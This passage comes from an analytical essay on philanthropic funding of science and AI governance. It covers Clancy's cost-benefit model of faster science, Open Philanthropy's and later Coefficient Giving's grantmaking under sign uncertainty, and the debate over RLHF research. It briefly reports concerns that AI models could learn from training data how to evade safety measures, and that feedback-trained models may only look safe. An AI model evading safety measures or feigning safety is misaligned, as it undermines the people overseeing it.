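| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even, simple version | 0.1545% | 0 | – |
| Break-even, preferred version | 0.1315% | – | 0 |

The experts' forecast reduces the return by more than a quarter, but it would have to be over three times as high to eliminate the return. In the preferred version, the return falls to zero if engineered pandemics kill about as many people every year as COVID-19 did in 2021. The size of the return differs almost fivefold between the simple and preferred versions, but the break-even point is nearly the same. One reason is that the preferred version reduces the gains from delaying the danger as well as those from science. In the simple version,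 delay leaves the population slightly larger permanently, but in the preferred version it helps only people alive at the time.

Whether faster science comes out as good or harmful is more sensitive to the 2% chance of radical change. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that he had chosen a cautious number and that others might ask why it wasn't 5%. At 5%, the familiar world has only about a 2% chance of lasting until the benefits arrive, and the break-even in the simple version falls to roughly 0.014%. Faster science would then be harmful on the experts' figures, even if extinction were impossible. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon has good reason to use the higher number.

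### Counting extinction

So far the model ignores whatever happens after the world changes beyond recognition, because nobody can tell whether a science policy from today would still help by then. Clancy accepted that extinction is different. If humanity dies out, its absence in a million years is easy to predict. He therefore added a second cost, which is approximately

*added chance of extinction per year × value of the future that extinction would destroy*

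The superforecasters' answers imply that the new biology adds a 1 in 625,000 chance of extinction each year, and the experts' answers imply 1 in 4,375. The two groups differ by a factor of 18 on the chance of dying in an engineered pandemic, but by a factor of about 143 on the chance of extinction.

Clancy measured the value of the future in years of present welfare, where one year is the total wellbeing of everyone alive today over a year. In the preferred version, a year of science is worth about 11 days with the superforecasters' figures and 8 with the experts'. Dividing 11 days by 1 in 625,000 gives about 19,000 years, so on the superforecasters' figures, faster science does harm if the future is worth more than that. On the experts' figures, the limit is 95 years. In the simple version, the limits are about 91,000 years for the superforecasters and 470 for the experts.

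The next table applies these figures to three views of the future. Thorstad's model gives a value of about 500 years if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth is roughly a million years.

| Value of the future at stake | Net value of a year of science, superforecasters' risk | Net value of a year of science, experts' risk |
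|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 11 days | 8 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | −33 days |
| 1 million years | −573 days | −82,500 days |

People can therefore accept all of the model's economic assumptions and still disagree about whether faster science is good. Those who expect a short future and trust the superforecasters should want faster science, while those who expect a very long future should not, whichever forecasts they trust. For futures of intermediate length, the answer depends on which group of forecasters is right about an event that has never happened.

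Clancy suggested that readers could also discount the far future. Valuing it at 95 years implies a discount rate of about 1.4% a year, which is within the range economists use. Valuing it at 19,000 years implies a rate of about 0.05%, which he considered extremely low. Some readers objected that constant discounting makes distant people almost worthless, so that people ten thousand years ago could have justified giving up all of present civilisation for a slightly better meal. Others defended the discount as a way to allow for ignorance about the future. That defence works for the benefits of a science policy, but not for extinction, because Clancy had called the effects of extinction predictable.

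### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy put the chance that the superforecasters were closer to the truth at three in four, and gave three reasons.

People who were better at predicting what others would say, and so perhaps understood their arguments better, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

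Participants who were more pessimistic about AI were also more pessimistic about unrelated risks. The third of participants most worried about AI thought a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, was 14 times as likely as the least worried third did. Clancy suspected that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, and that superforecasters have more chances to discover their own biases.

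His last reason was the two groups' track records, though he found very little evidence about them. In a project reported in 2014, experts had estimated the chances of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and there was apparently one attack. Clancy pointed out that one more would have changed the result.

All this is some reason to lower the experts' estimates, but a much weaker reason to trust a figure as precise as 1 in 625,000. Forecasters answered the question about extinction in a survey after the tournament, and had debated it less thoroughly than smaller pandemics. The question's wording may also have affected their answers. A comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* highlights a finding that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.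 Nobody has shown that superforecasters or experts react this way, but a far smaller error would be enough to change whether faster science comes out as good or harmful.

### Which technologies come first

A different objection is that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed of science. On this view, funders should speed up protective technologies but not dangerous ones, a strategy called differential technological development. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Clancy for 80,000 Hours, asked why careful funders couldn't get the good technologies without the bad ones.

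Clancy answered that Open Philanthropy already chose projects this way in biosecurity and AI, but that some valuable reforms affect all of science at once. Admitting more skilled immigrants, for instance, speeds up whatever they work on. Predictions also fail over long periods. Demand for video games helped produce the fast, cheap chips that made large language models possible. The mathematician John von Neumann, writing in the early nuclear age, thought it impossible to separate safe from dangerous research more than five or ten years ahead.

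These are good reasons to doubt that funders can control the order precisely, but in Clancy's own model even a little control could achieve a lot. With a 2% annual chance of radical change, the dangerous period lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early makes it about 2% longer. A programme that started it a year early but also permanently cut the annual risk of extinction by more than 2% would make extinction less likely overall. Clancy thought a cut that large would be hard to achieve, since a year of ordinary science lowers natural death rates by only about 0.26%, but a programme aimed at protection could plausibly do better than average science.

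Faster science shortens the period of danger only if it also brings forward the end of that period. In Clancy's example, the danger starts in 10 years and a miracle cure ends it in 30. Doubling the speed of science moves those dates to 5 and 15 years, which halves the time in danger from 20 years to 10. But if safety depends on stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring, and these still take 30 years, faster science leaves humanity in danger for 25 years.

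Clancy gave the racing argument about a 50% chance of being right. In its favour, scientists can change direction quickly. For example, soon after COVID-19 appeared, about one in 20 new papers were about it. But the vaccines that helped end the pandemic relied on decades of earlier research.

He thought it equally likely that delay was useless, because the dangerous discoveries have already been published and AI will eventually help people use them. Slowing science would then give up its benefits without preventing any harm. In that case, the return is positive no matter how severe the danger is, and in the simple version it is 305 even using the experts' figures.

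### From a probability to a policy

Clancy gave a 25% chance that the experts were right, a 50% chance that slowing science could still delay the danger, and a 50% chance that faster science could not shorten it. He multiplied these to get about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction, and concluded that faster science was more than 90% likely to be good.

That conclusion accounts for the probabilities of good and harm but not their sizes. Clancy acknowledged that the losses in the 6% of cases might outweigh the gains in all the others, but he declined to calculate the total because he distrusted models so far removed from experience. With the figures above, the losses outweigh the gains if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare, ignoring any chance that faster science reduces the risk of extinction.

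The same judgements imply a 6% chance that the experts are right, delay is still possible and faster science shortens the dangerous period. So Clancy considered faster science about as likely to lower a serious extinction risk as to raise it. For a donor who values the far future highly, whether faster science is good or bad depends on which of these two effects is larger, and he estimated neither. His position on extinction is therefore close to what Muehlhauser reported about AI projects, although Clancy still recommended direct funding.

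He recommended treating faster science and safer technology as separate goals and funding both, with somewhat more weight on speed. He compared this with climate policy, where a government can both encourage economic growth and subsidise renewable energy. Funders would still watch for exceptions, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

Open Philanthropy adopted a similar approach, which Clancy called "safe acceleration". During the study, his team had assumed by default that a grant might do harm, and it favoured social science, which few people expect to be misused. Afterwards it treated faster science as probably good, but gave the biosecurity team a chance to flag dangerous projects. Some colleagues still doubted that faster science was good by itself, but most agreed that it was good when combined with work to reduce the risks.

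Funding two kinds of work together can do good overall even if one of them is harmful. If speeding up science does 5 units of harm and the safety work does 20 units of good, funding both does a net 15 units of good, but funding only the safety work does 20. The colleagues' agreement was enough to let the programme continue, but it did not establish that funding faster science was helping.

### Later revisions

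Clancy's first version, in 2023, put the preferred return at about 220. In 2024 he added the long delay before new technology reaches most of the world, which reduced the return to 69. The break-even levels of danger also fell, from 0.2–0.5% a year to 0.13–0.15%. On the experts' figures, the value of the future above which faster science does harm fell from at least 400 years to as little as 95. These changes all weakened the case for faster science, but the recommendation stayed the same.

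The Unjournal, which also commissioned reviews of ALLFED's paper, published evaluations by Mike Hinge (2024) and Gregory Lewis (2024), among others, and a response from Clancy (2024). A reader elsewhere raised a possible harm that the model leaves out, the suffering of farm animals. Technical progress, including selective breeding, has helped factory farming expand, and counting this suffering could change the result considerably.

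Even the revised return of about 70 was below Open Philanthropy's bar for grants, so the organisation had no reason to pay for average science. The case for Clancy's programme was that its grants could make research funded by others more productive. In an illustration with invented numbers, spending $1 billion a year makes the world's $360 billion of science 10% more productive. This is equivalent to adding $36 billion of research, which at a return of 70 is worth about $2.5 trillion. If faster science were harmful, the programme would increase the harm by the same multiple.

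In 2025 Open Philanthropy, soon to be renamed Coefficient Giving, launched a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress over three years. In April 2026 Clancy estimated in his newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*, what the United States would gain if growth per person rose from 2% to 2.1% for a single year. An extra $90 a year for 340 million people over 25 years comes to $765 billion, and an extra 1.8 days of life each adds $479 billion, for a total of about $1.2 trillion. This rough calculation counts only income and health, and leaves out any harm from dangerous technology. A more detailed model, which he released as an online calculator, gave the same total. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the fund uses a similar but not identical approach to value policies that affect growth.

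## Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants

Muehlhauser had publicly explained his doubts about AI projects the year before he replied to Zhang. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he described how his AI governance team chose what to fund. He defined AI governance broadly as the laws, norms and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that shape how AI affects society. The team was mainly concerned with transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

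Muehlhauser began with a success in nuclear security. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to more than 27,000 nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law later that year to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The aim was clear, since hardly anyone wanted the weapons to reach terrorists or hostile states. Muehlhauser hoped to fund AI work with results on that scale, but he could find few goals he was confident would help.

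### Goals that could help or harm

His team was looking for intermediate goals, which a funder pursues because they may improve the long-run outcome. One candidate was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. It might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Another was faster AI development. The extra economic growth might make it easier for political opponents to find deals that benefit everyone, but people would have less time to work out how to manage powerful systems.

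Muehlhauser doubted whether success in these cases would be good, in addition to the usual doubt about whether a project will succeed. A campaign for regulation could achieve all its goals and still make the world more dangerous. Evidence that a group is good at winning campaigns doesn't reduce the doubt about whether winning would be good, because a more skilful group does more damage if its goal is harmful.

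Muehlhauser wrote that this sign uncertainty often lowered a goal's expected value so much that Open Philanthropy did not prioritise it, and he showed how in a footnote.

### How possible harm leads to a refusal

The footnote describes a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Suppose instead that the chance of producing nothing is 40%, and the remaining 20% is a chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value is then

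*0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20*

or one unit for every $50,000. The chance of success is still 40%, and the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but it is worth half as much.

Open Philanthropy practises what it calls hits-based giving, backing many projects that are unlikely to succeed and expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. Muehlhauser pointed out that this approach can withstand more failures if they achieve nothing than if they do damage.

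The lower value matters because a grant must also meet the funder's bar for cost-effectiveness. Muehlhauser did not specify a bar in his example, but suppose it were one unit per $40,000. The funder would then make the first grant and refuse the second, even though the second does good on average. The table below keeps the 40% chance of benefit and varies the chance of an equally large harm.

| Chance of harm | Expected value of the $1 million grant | Cost per unit | Decision, if the bar is $40,000 per unit |
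|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $25,000 | Fund |
| 10% | 30 | $33,000 | Fund |
| 20% | 20 | $50,000 | Refuse |
| 30% | 10 | $100,000 | Refuse |
| 38% | 2 | $500,000 | Refuse |
| 40% | 0 | – | Refuse |

With this bar, the funder refuses any grant with more than a 15% chance of harm, but a grant is worse than doing nothing only if that chance is above 40%. So a funder that rejects an AI project because of sign uncertainty may still think the project would do more good than harm.

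Halving each project's value can't fully explain why Muehlhauser's team funded so little direct work. It would change the decision only for projects already close to the bar, and published estimates for longtermist projects differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. If the possible benefit and harm in his example were 1,000 units each instead of 100, the grant with a 20% chance of harm would be worth 200 units and would pass easily. Sign uncertainty could rule out most direct projects only if most of them were near the bar or if harm was almost as likely as benefit, as in the 38% row. Muehlhauser's later phrase "nearly as likely" suggests the second explanation.

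Outsiders cannot check this, because the funder was still deciding what bar to set for longtermist grants. Its traditional standard, the "100x bar", had risen to roughly 1,000x by 2021, but staff used a different threshold for longtermist work.

Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want, though it arose there too. He didn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that whether a law does good or harm depends largely on how companies and rival governments respond to it, which is hard to predict.

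### What the team funded instead

Muehlhauser listed four kinds of grant that the team tended to make as a result.

| Kind of grant | Examples | Meta-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on how AI may develop and which intermediate goals would help | GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford | Yes |
| Research and advocacy for the few goals the team already thought would help | Work on how to become highly confident that an advanced AI system is safe, and on making people aware of how hard this is | No |
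| Building the field | Scholarships and advice on careers in AI policy | Yes |
| Training and advice for governments and companies | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank | Mostly |

The last kind is harder to classify than the others. Teaching officials about AI prepares them for later decisions, but it can also affect their current decisions, for example on technological competition between the great powers. The advocacy in the second row is the only clear case of pushing for a particular result. At the time, the team had no concrete list of goals it considered beneficial, because its views were changing too quickly.

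Muehlhauser also listed 37 grants, made between 2015 and 2020, that aimed at least partly to improve AI governance. By his rough estimates, 22 of them spent more than 90% of their money on it. Most recipients were universities, think tanks and research groups, though the list also includes a 2017 grant to the AI company OpenAI, whose effects people still dispute. He suspected that a good deal of governance work, by the funder's grantees and by others, had improved the odds of a good outcome. But he presumed that each piece had helped only very slightly, and he usually still had some doubt about whether it had helped at all.

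### Little agreement among specialists

Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (July 2021) gave a more detailed account for readers already familiar with effective altruism. His team had struggled for years to find enough good grants, and he described three bottlenecks.

- Few people were longtermists. He guessed a few thousand worldwide, and only some of them had the skills for AI governance. Most of the team's grants therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share its longtermist aims.
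- Nobody knew which intermediate goals did enough good for the money, or even which did more good than harm.
- It was hard to design research projects that would answer that question if the researchers were not thinking about the long-term future themselves, because they would approach the problem differently.

These problems made one another worse. A funder without a clear goal needs people who share its aims and can work out what to do, and Muehlhauser lacked such people. A malaria charity, by contrast, can hire nurses who have never heard of effective altruism, because everyone knows what the nurses are supposed to achieve.

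He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and reported "very little consensus" on which were net-positive. They also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress was safer, and about how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. There might even be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the field with more views. People seemed to have reached agreement more easily in longtermist work on pandemics, another area the funder worked in.

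Specialists can disagree with one another even when each is confident. Suppose half are 90% sure that regulation helps and the other half are 90% sure that it harms. Each has good reason to act, but a funder who trusts both groups equally is left with even odds of help or harm. Muehlhauser thought a funder could spend heavily without waiting for consensus, but he also thought the disagreement in this case reflected questions that were hard to settle with evidence. A later survey, in 2022, asked specialists about many goals one by one.

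A reader who had worked on long-term decisions in government was surprised by this account. The reader had found almost no published work on choosing intermediate goals and thought progress would be fairly easy. One goal that seemed safe to the reader was ensuring that people with influence over AI could make good decisions when they needed to.

Muehlhauser replied that there had been a fair amount of private work on goals, but it usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. Specialists disagreed even about whether governments should become better informed about AI. Some thought this would do harm, and others thought it would not matter much. Since the work on goals is private, outsiders cannot judge whether it failed because the questions have no clear answer or because the work was not good enough.

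He advised that, while the uncertainty lasted, longtermists build up skills and credibility for a possible "AI crunch time", when people would make many of the most important decisions about AI. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century.

### Twelve policies in 2023

Less than two years later, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) named 12 policies that he thought would reduce existential risk from AI in expectation. He recalled his earlier statement about how hard it was to know what would help, and wrote that "much has changed since then".

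The list included licences for developing the most capable models and for assembling large clusters of advanced chips. Developers would have to protect their models from theft, submit them to independent safety tests and report certain incidents. He also wanted a way to shut down large data centres quickly in an emergency. Most of the list was regulation, which he had given as one of two examples of a goal where it was unclear whether pursuing it would help or harm.

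Muehlhauser gave few of his reasons and warned that the list should not convince anyone, but he commented on both of his earlier examples. He had worried that regulation would favour less careful countries, but now suggested that the United States could act first and persuade other influential countries to join it, as it had after restricting chip exports in October 2022. On the speed of AI development, he thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI down during the most dangerous period than to slow it down immediately. Someone who doubts that slowing AI now would help could still want governments to be able to slow it later, provided they would use that ability well.

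He wrote that none of the policies had received enough scrutiny and that there were many ways they could do more harm than good. Even public funding for alignment research could backfire if the government defined the research too loosely, because the money might advance AI's abilities faster than methods for controlling it.

He had already reversed his view of measures to strengthen the American AI industry, such as subsidies for chip factories and AI research. In 2022 he weakly favoured them, but by 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

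These were his personal opinions, not the funder's policy. He disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, unpaid and without shares. The list shows that the person in charge of the governance grants now thought some policies were more likely to help than harm, but not that he would fund campaigns to enact them.

Open Philanthropy made its position clearer in July 2024, when it invited proposals for governance work in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024). Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six areas, including detailed policy proposals for governments, rules for AI companies and international agreements. The call also offered money for training programmes and for research into which strategies would work, so the older meta-level grants continued alongside the new ones.

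Staff assessed whether applicants had identified the main ways their projects could do damage, but did not require projects to be free of risk. The first stage focused on the applicant's plan, record and judgement, and staff looked more closely at possible harm only in proposals that passed. Muehlhauser's team had once avoided many goals because it could not tell whether achieving them would help, but in this call possible harm was one consideration in judging each proposal. The call closed in January 2026, when the funder decided to spend more staff time finding gaps in the field and filling them itself.

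### From millions to a billion dollars a year

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from these other donors, over twice as much as the year before. When there are several donors, one donor's refusal to fund a project is not necessarily strong evidence about the project's merits. Before the name change, lukeprog wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He added that Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors, but had found only a few that met its bar in years of searching.

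Coefficient Giving's spending on AI grew much faster than it had predicted. In March, its chief executive warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Some months later, the organisation reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

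The chief executive's letter put technical safety research, which tries to solve the problem directly, at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If both sets of figures use the same definitions, its share of the total rose from about 27% to 45%. Neither source gives a separate total for governance, so it is unclear how much went to the policy work that had troubled Muehlhauser most. Some grants are also not public, and *AI safety funder bulletin* reports finding no total for them.

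Individual grants show the mixture better. Most of the grants in the table below come from Coefficient Giving's 2026 update. Two from 2025 come from copies of the funder's grant notes in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* and *FAR.AI*.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Direct or meta-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new organisation | $160 million | Alignment research | Direct |
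| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Technical safety research | Direct |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and analysis on AI progress | Meta-level |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | General support for a policy think tank | Mostly direct |
| An institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up | $10 million at first | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety | Meta-level |
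| FAR.AI | $6.65 million over two years | Events and outreach to build the field | Meta-level |

The money for Resolution and Redwood pays for attempts to make AI systems safe, while Epoch's work mainly helps other people decide what to do. The labels are debatable, since alignment research also produces knowledge for later use, and someone could stretch Muehlhauser's word "meta" to cover it.

The chief executive's letter also gave a simpler reason for the early meta-level grants. The field was small and short of both talent and "strategic clarity", so the funder mostly paid for talent pipelines and new research centres. In 2019, for instance, it gave $250,000 to a student-run side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group under that name had five fellows, and by 2026 MATS was taking about 100 at a time. A funder with few direct projects to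 choose from would have favoured training even if it had known whether each project would help or harm. Muehlhauser's doubts about direct work were therefore probably only part of the reason for the early pattern of grants.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller source of AI grants, closed while Coefficient Giving was expanding. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average (Lundin 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). The fund belonged to EA Funds, which was separate from Open Philanthropy but had received its support and shared staff with it. *EA Funds organisational update* explains that the two organisations later decided to become more independent of each other.

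The fund's head, Caleb Parikh, announced its closure in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. He wrote that other funders had moved into its area and that its managers had other valuable things to do. Some of the grants he most wanted to make, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy, also created legal and reputational risks for the organisation that housed the fund. None of these reasons was that AI projects were as likely to harm the world as help it.

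The managers planned to give about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Longview Philanthropy was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so donors lost two established options at about the same time.

Lowe Lundin, who leads the new fund, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest. That reasoning works if failed grants only waste money. In Muehlhauser's example, a fund that counted every failure as zero would value both grants at 40 units, although the second is worth only 20.

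### Whether the funder still reasons this way

Coefficient Giving still applies the 2020 reasoning about the bar. Muehlhauser said in May 2026 that some AI groups could do good with more money but don't clear the bar, and the organisation said in an update later that year that it would keep turning down good proposals.

In 2021 the team could not spend its money as quickly as it wanted because it did not know which goals to support. That problem had largely gone by 2026, when the main obstacle was a lack of staff to assess projects and recruit people to run them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of new projects needed someone to start them, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for checking that countries or companies keep their agreements, and more specialised independent auditors.

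Doubts about whether policies will help or harm persist in a different form. Caleb Watney, who joined Coefficient Giving in 2026 as head of public policy, plans to favour policies that keep options open and do good across many possible futures. He argued in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that it is surprisingly hard to know which technical limits governments should enforce today. Two or three years earlier, he wrote, AI safety researchers had generally wanted to include alignment research in models' training data, but the emerging view was now that it should be left out because it could teach models how to evade safety measures.

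Watney's solution is to strengthen the institutions that will make later decisions, and to prepare detailed proposals that legislators can use when a crisis makes them ready to act. He drew partly on *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which argues for ensuring that governments can make good decisions when they need to. One of Watney's examples is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses advanced AI. He estimated that a version able to carry out the government's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year, and saw "essentially no downside" to it.

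Some of the specialists Muehlhauser consulted before 2021 would probably have disagreed, since they did not accept even better-informed government as a safe goal. A more capable agency can enforce a bad rule as effectively as a good one. Watney answers that institutions need to be wise as well as capable, but a funder can pay for expertise more easily than for wisdom. His approach makes choosing the right policy today less important, but relies on governments to choose well later.

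Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Its investigations are shorter, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, Cari Tuna regretted having waited for more research before acting on lead poisoning, and said that uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction. But everyone knew that less lead exposure was better for children, so waiting did them no good. When nobody knows whether an AI policy will help or harm, waiting delays any harm as well as any benefit.

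The larger budget may have changed some decisions without any new evidence about whether the grants help or harm. A funder with a growing budget normally runs through its best options and has to accept grants that do less good per dollar. If the bar in the earlier example moved from $40,000 per unit to $60,000, the grant with a 20% chance of harm would pass on the same evidence. Coefficient Giving has not said that it lowered its bar for AI, and it has gained experience and better projects since 2020. But its public accounts of the change include no probabilities of harm, so outsiders can't tell how much of the new spending reflects greater confidence that the projects help.

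## AI projects whose direction of effect is disputed

Muehlhauser based his report of "very little consensus" among AI governance specialists on his own conversations. Open Philanthropy later commissioned a more systematic check, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, the researchers sent it to 229 people they considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied.

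Rethink Priorities asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. Respondents also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and described their "theory of victory", the main plan they thought could get humanity through the arrival of transformative AI.

The public announcement gives no results for individual goals, so it doesn't show which goals divided the specialists most or how many of them thought that funding a given goal would do harm. Those results are in an online folder, and Rethink Priorities asks everyone who opens it to follow a policy on sharing the contents. Readers at first had to request access, but Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed. A respondent who disliked the idea of funding a goal might also have thought it a waste of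 money rather than harmful, the same ambiguity that arose between Zhang's "negative" and Muehlhauser's "net-negative".

Agreement among these respondents is less informative than disagreement. Many people in this small field have read the same essays and worked at the same few organisations, and some probably depended on the funder that commissioned the survey. If 90 of the 107 had favoured a goal, that would be much weaker evidence than 90 independent opinions. A split would be more informative, because people with similar aims and reading would be disagreeing about what a policy would do. The survey also left out most people who think the whole field does harm, since few of them would count as specialists in it.

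In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues studied a related question by asking 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should adopt each of 50 safety practices. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. All but one of the practices had majority support. Support was overwhelming for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities, bringing in outside auditors, restricting how people use a model, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most opposition, at 16.2%.

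Opposition from one expert in six is far from even odds. But these experts were judging what a careful company should do, not which campaigns a donor should fund. A company does little harm by testing its own model before release, but a law requiring the tests might drive developers to another country. The most disputed practice was also one that could delay the most advanced models.

The 2022 survey came just before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. Someone who worked on the survey later wrote that ChatGPT and other events had created new opportunities for policy, and that readers might notice odd omissions. Much of the evidence in three older disputes, about a research method, a grant and a policy, comes from the same events.

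### Training models from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model in three steps. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He saw it as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided.

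Some safety researchers say that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mainly sped up commercial AI. Christiano (2023) defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that more ambitious methods reuse the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and must still learn from the judge's verdicts. He also expected researchers to learn more about how such training fails by doing it than by arguing about it, and thought few people would take warnings about those failures seriously before anyone had built the basic version.

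Critics say the method could cause harm in two ways. A model that does what people ask is easier to sell, so the method could attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner. And a model trained to please its raters may only look safe, which could hide problems until they are serious. Christiano replied to the first point that the method mattered little to companies' income at the time, and that others would have developed it once it did. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. On the second point, he noted that researchers can still train models without feedback to study them.

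ChatGPT made that answer harder to defend. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano gave more credit to the easy chat interface, and thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as human feedback.

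Christiano and Habryka disagreed less when they discussed dates. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Whether those lost weeks outweigh the benefits depends on how much extra preparation time lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year would lower it by 2 percentage points, and that human feedback accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, as Habryka guessed. Each lost week would then add about 0.02 points to the risk, and 16 lost weeks would add about 0.3 points. The research did good overall if it lowered the risk by more than that in other ways, but neither of them estimated that reduction.

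Christiano's claim about the method's commercial importance now looks wrong, because evidence that the method mattered commercially has grown. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, collected much of this evidence. His *What just happened?* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had learned only from examples. The smaller model may have had an unfair advantage, since it had trained on such raters' preferences. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and he later said that a real chatbot needed it.

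Christiano's other defence was that someone else would have done the same work. One reader replied that in that case his research had made no difference, and that otherwise it had done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano disagreed on both counts, arguing that doing something earlier matters even if others would have done it eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His defence applies to the benefits as well as the harm. If company engineers would have built the method 18 months later, safety researchers are responsible for only 18 months' worth of each, which makes the net effect smaller but doesn't determine whether it is good or bad.

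The main benefit of starting early was a head start on the more ambitious methods, which have a poor record. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, they never arrived. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work had not succeeded with the models of the time. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need, so researchers could have waited and worked on something else.

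Christiano also argued that avoiding the method would only have delayed progress, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then advanced faster once they noticed their mistake. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this kind of argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit AI progress.

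Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI on hard tasks, made the best case for the benefits. He accepted many of Ngo's examples of commercial gain and agreed that the argument about postponed progress looked weaker in hindsight. But he pointed out that AI systems could now do great damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in readable language, and that they can help with safety research. He thought training methods like Christiano's had probably contributed to this. He also defended starting with the simple method, because without it nobody could tell whether debate added anything. Ngo replied that most of these good results were due to luck.

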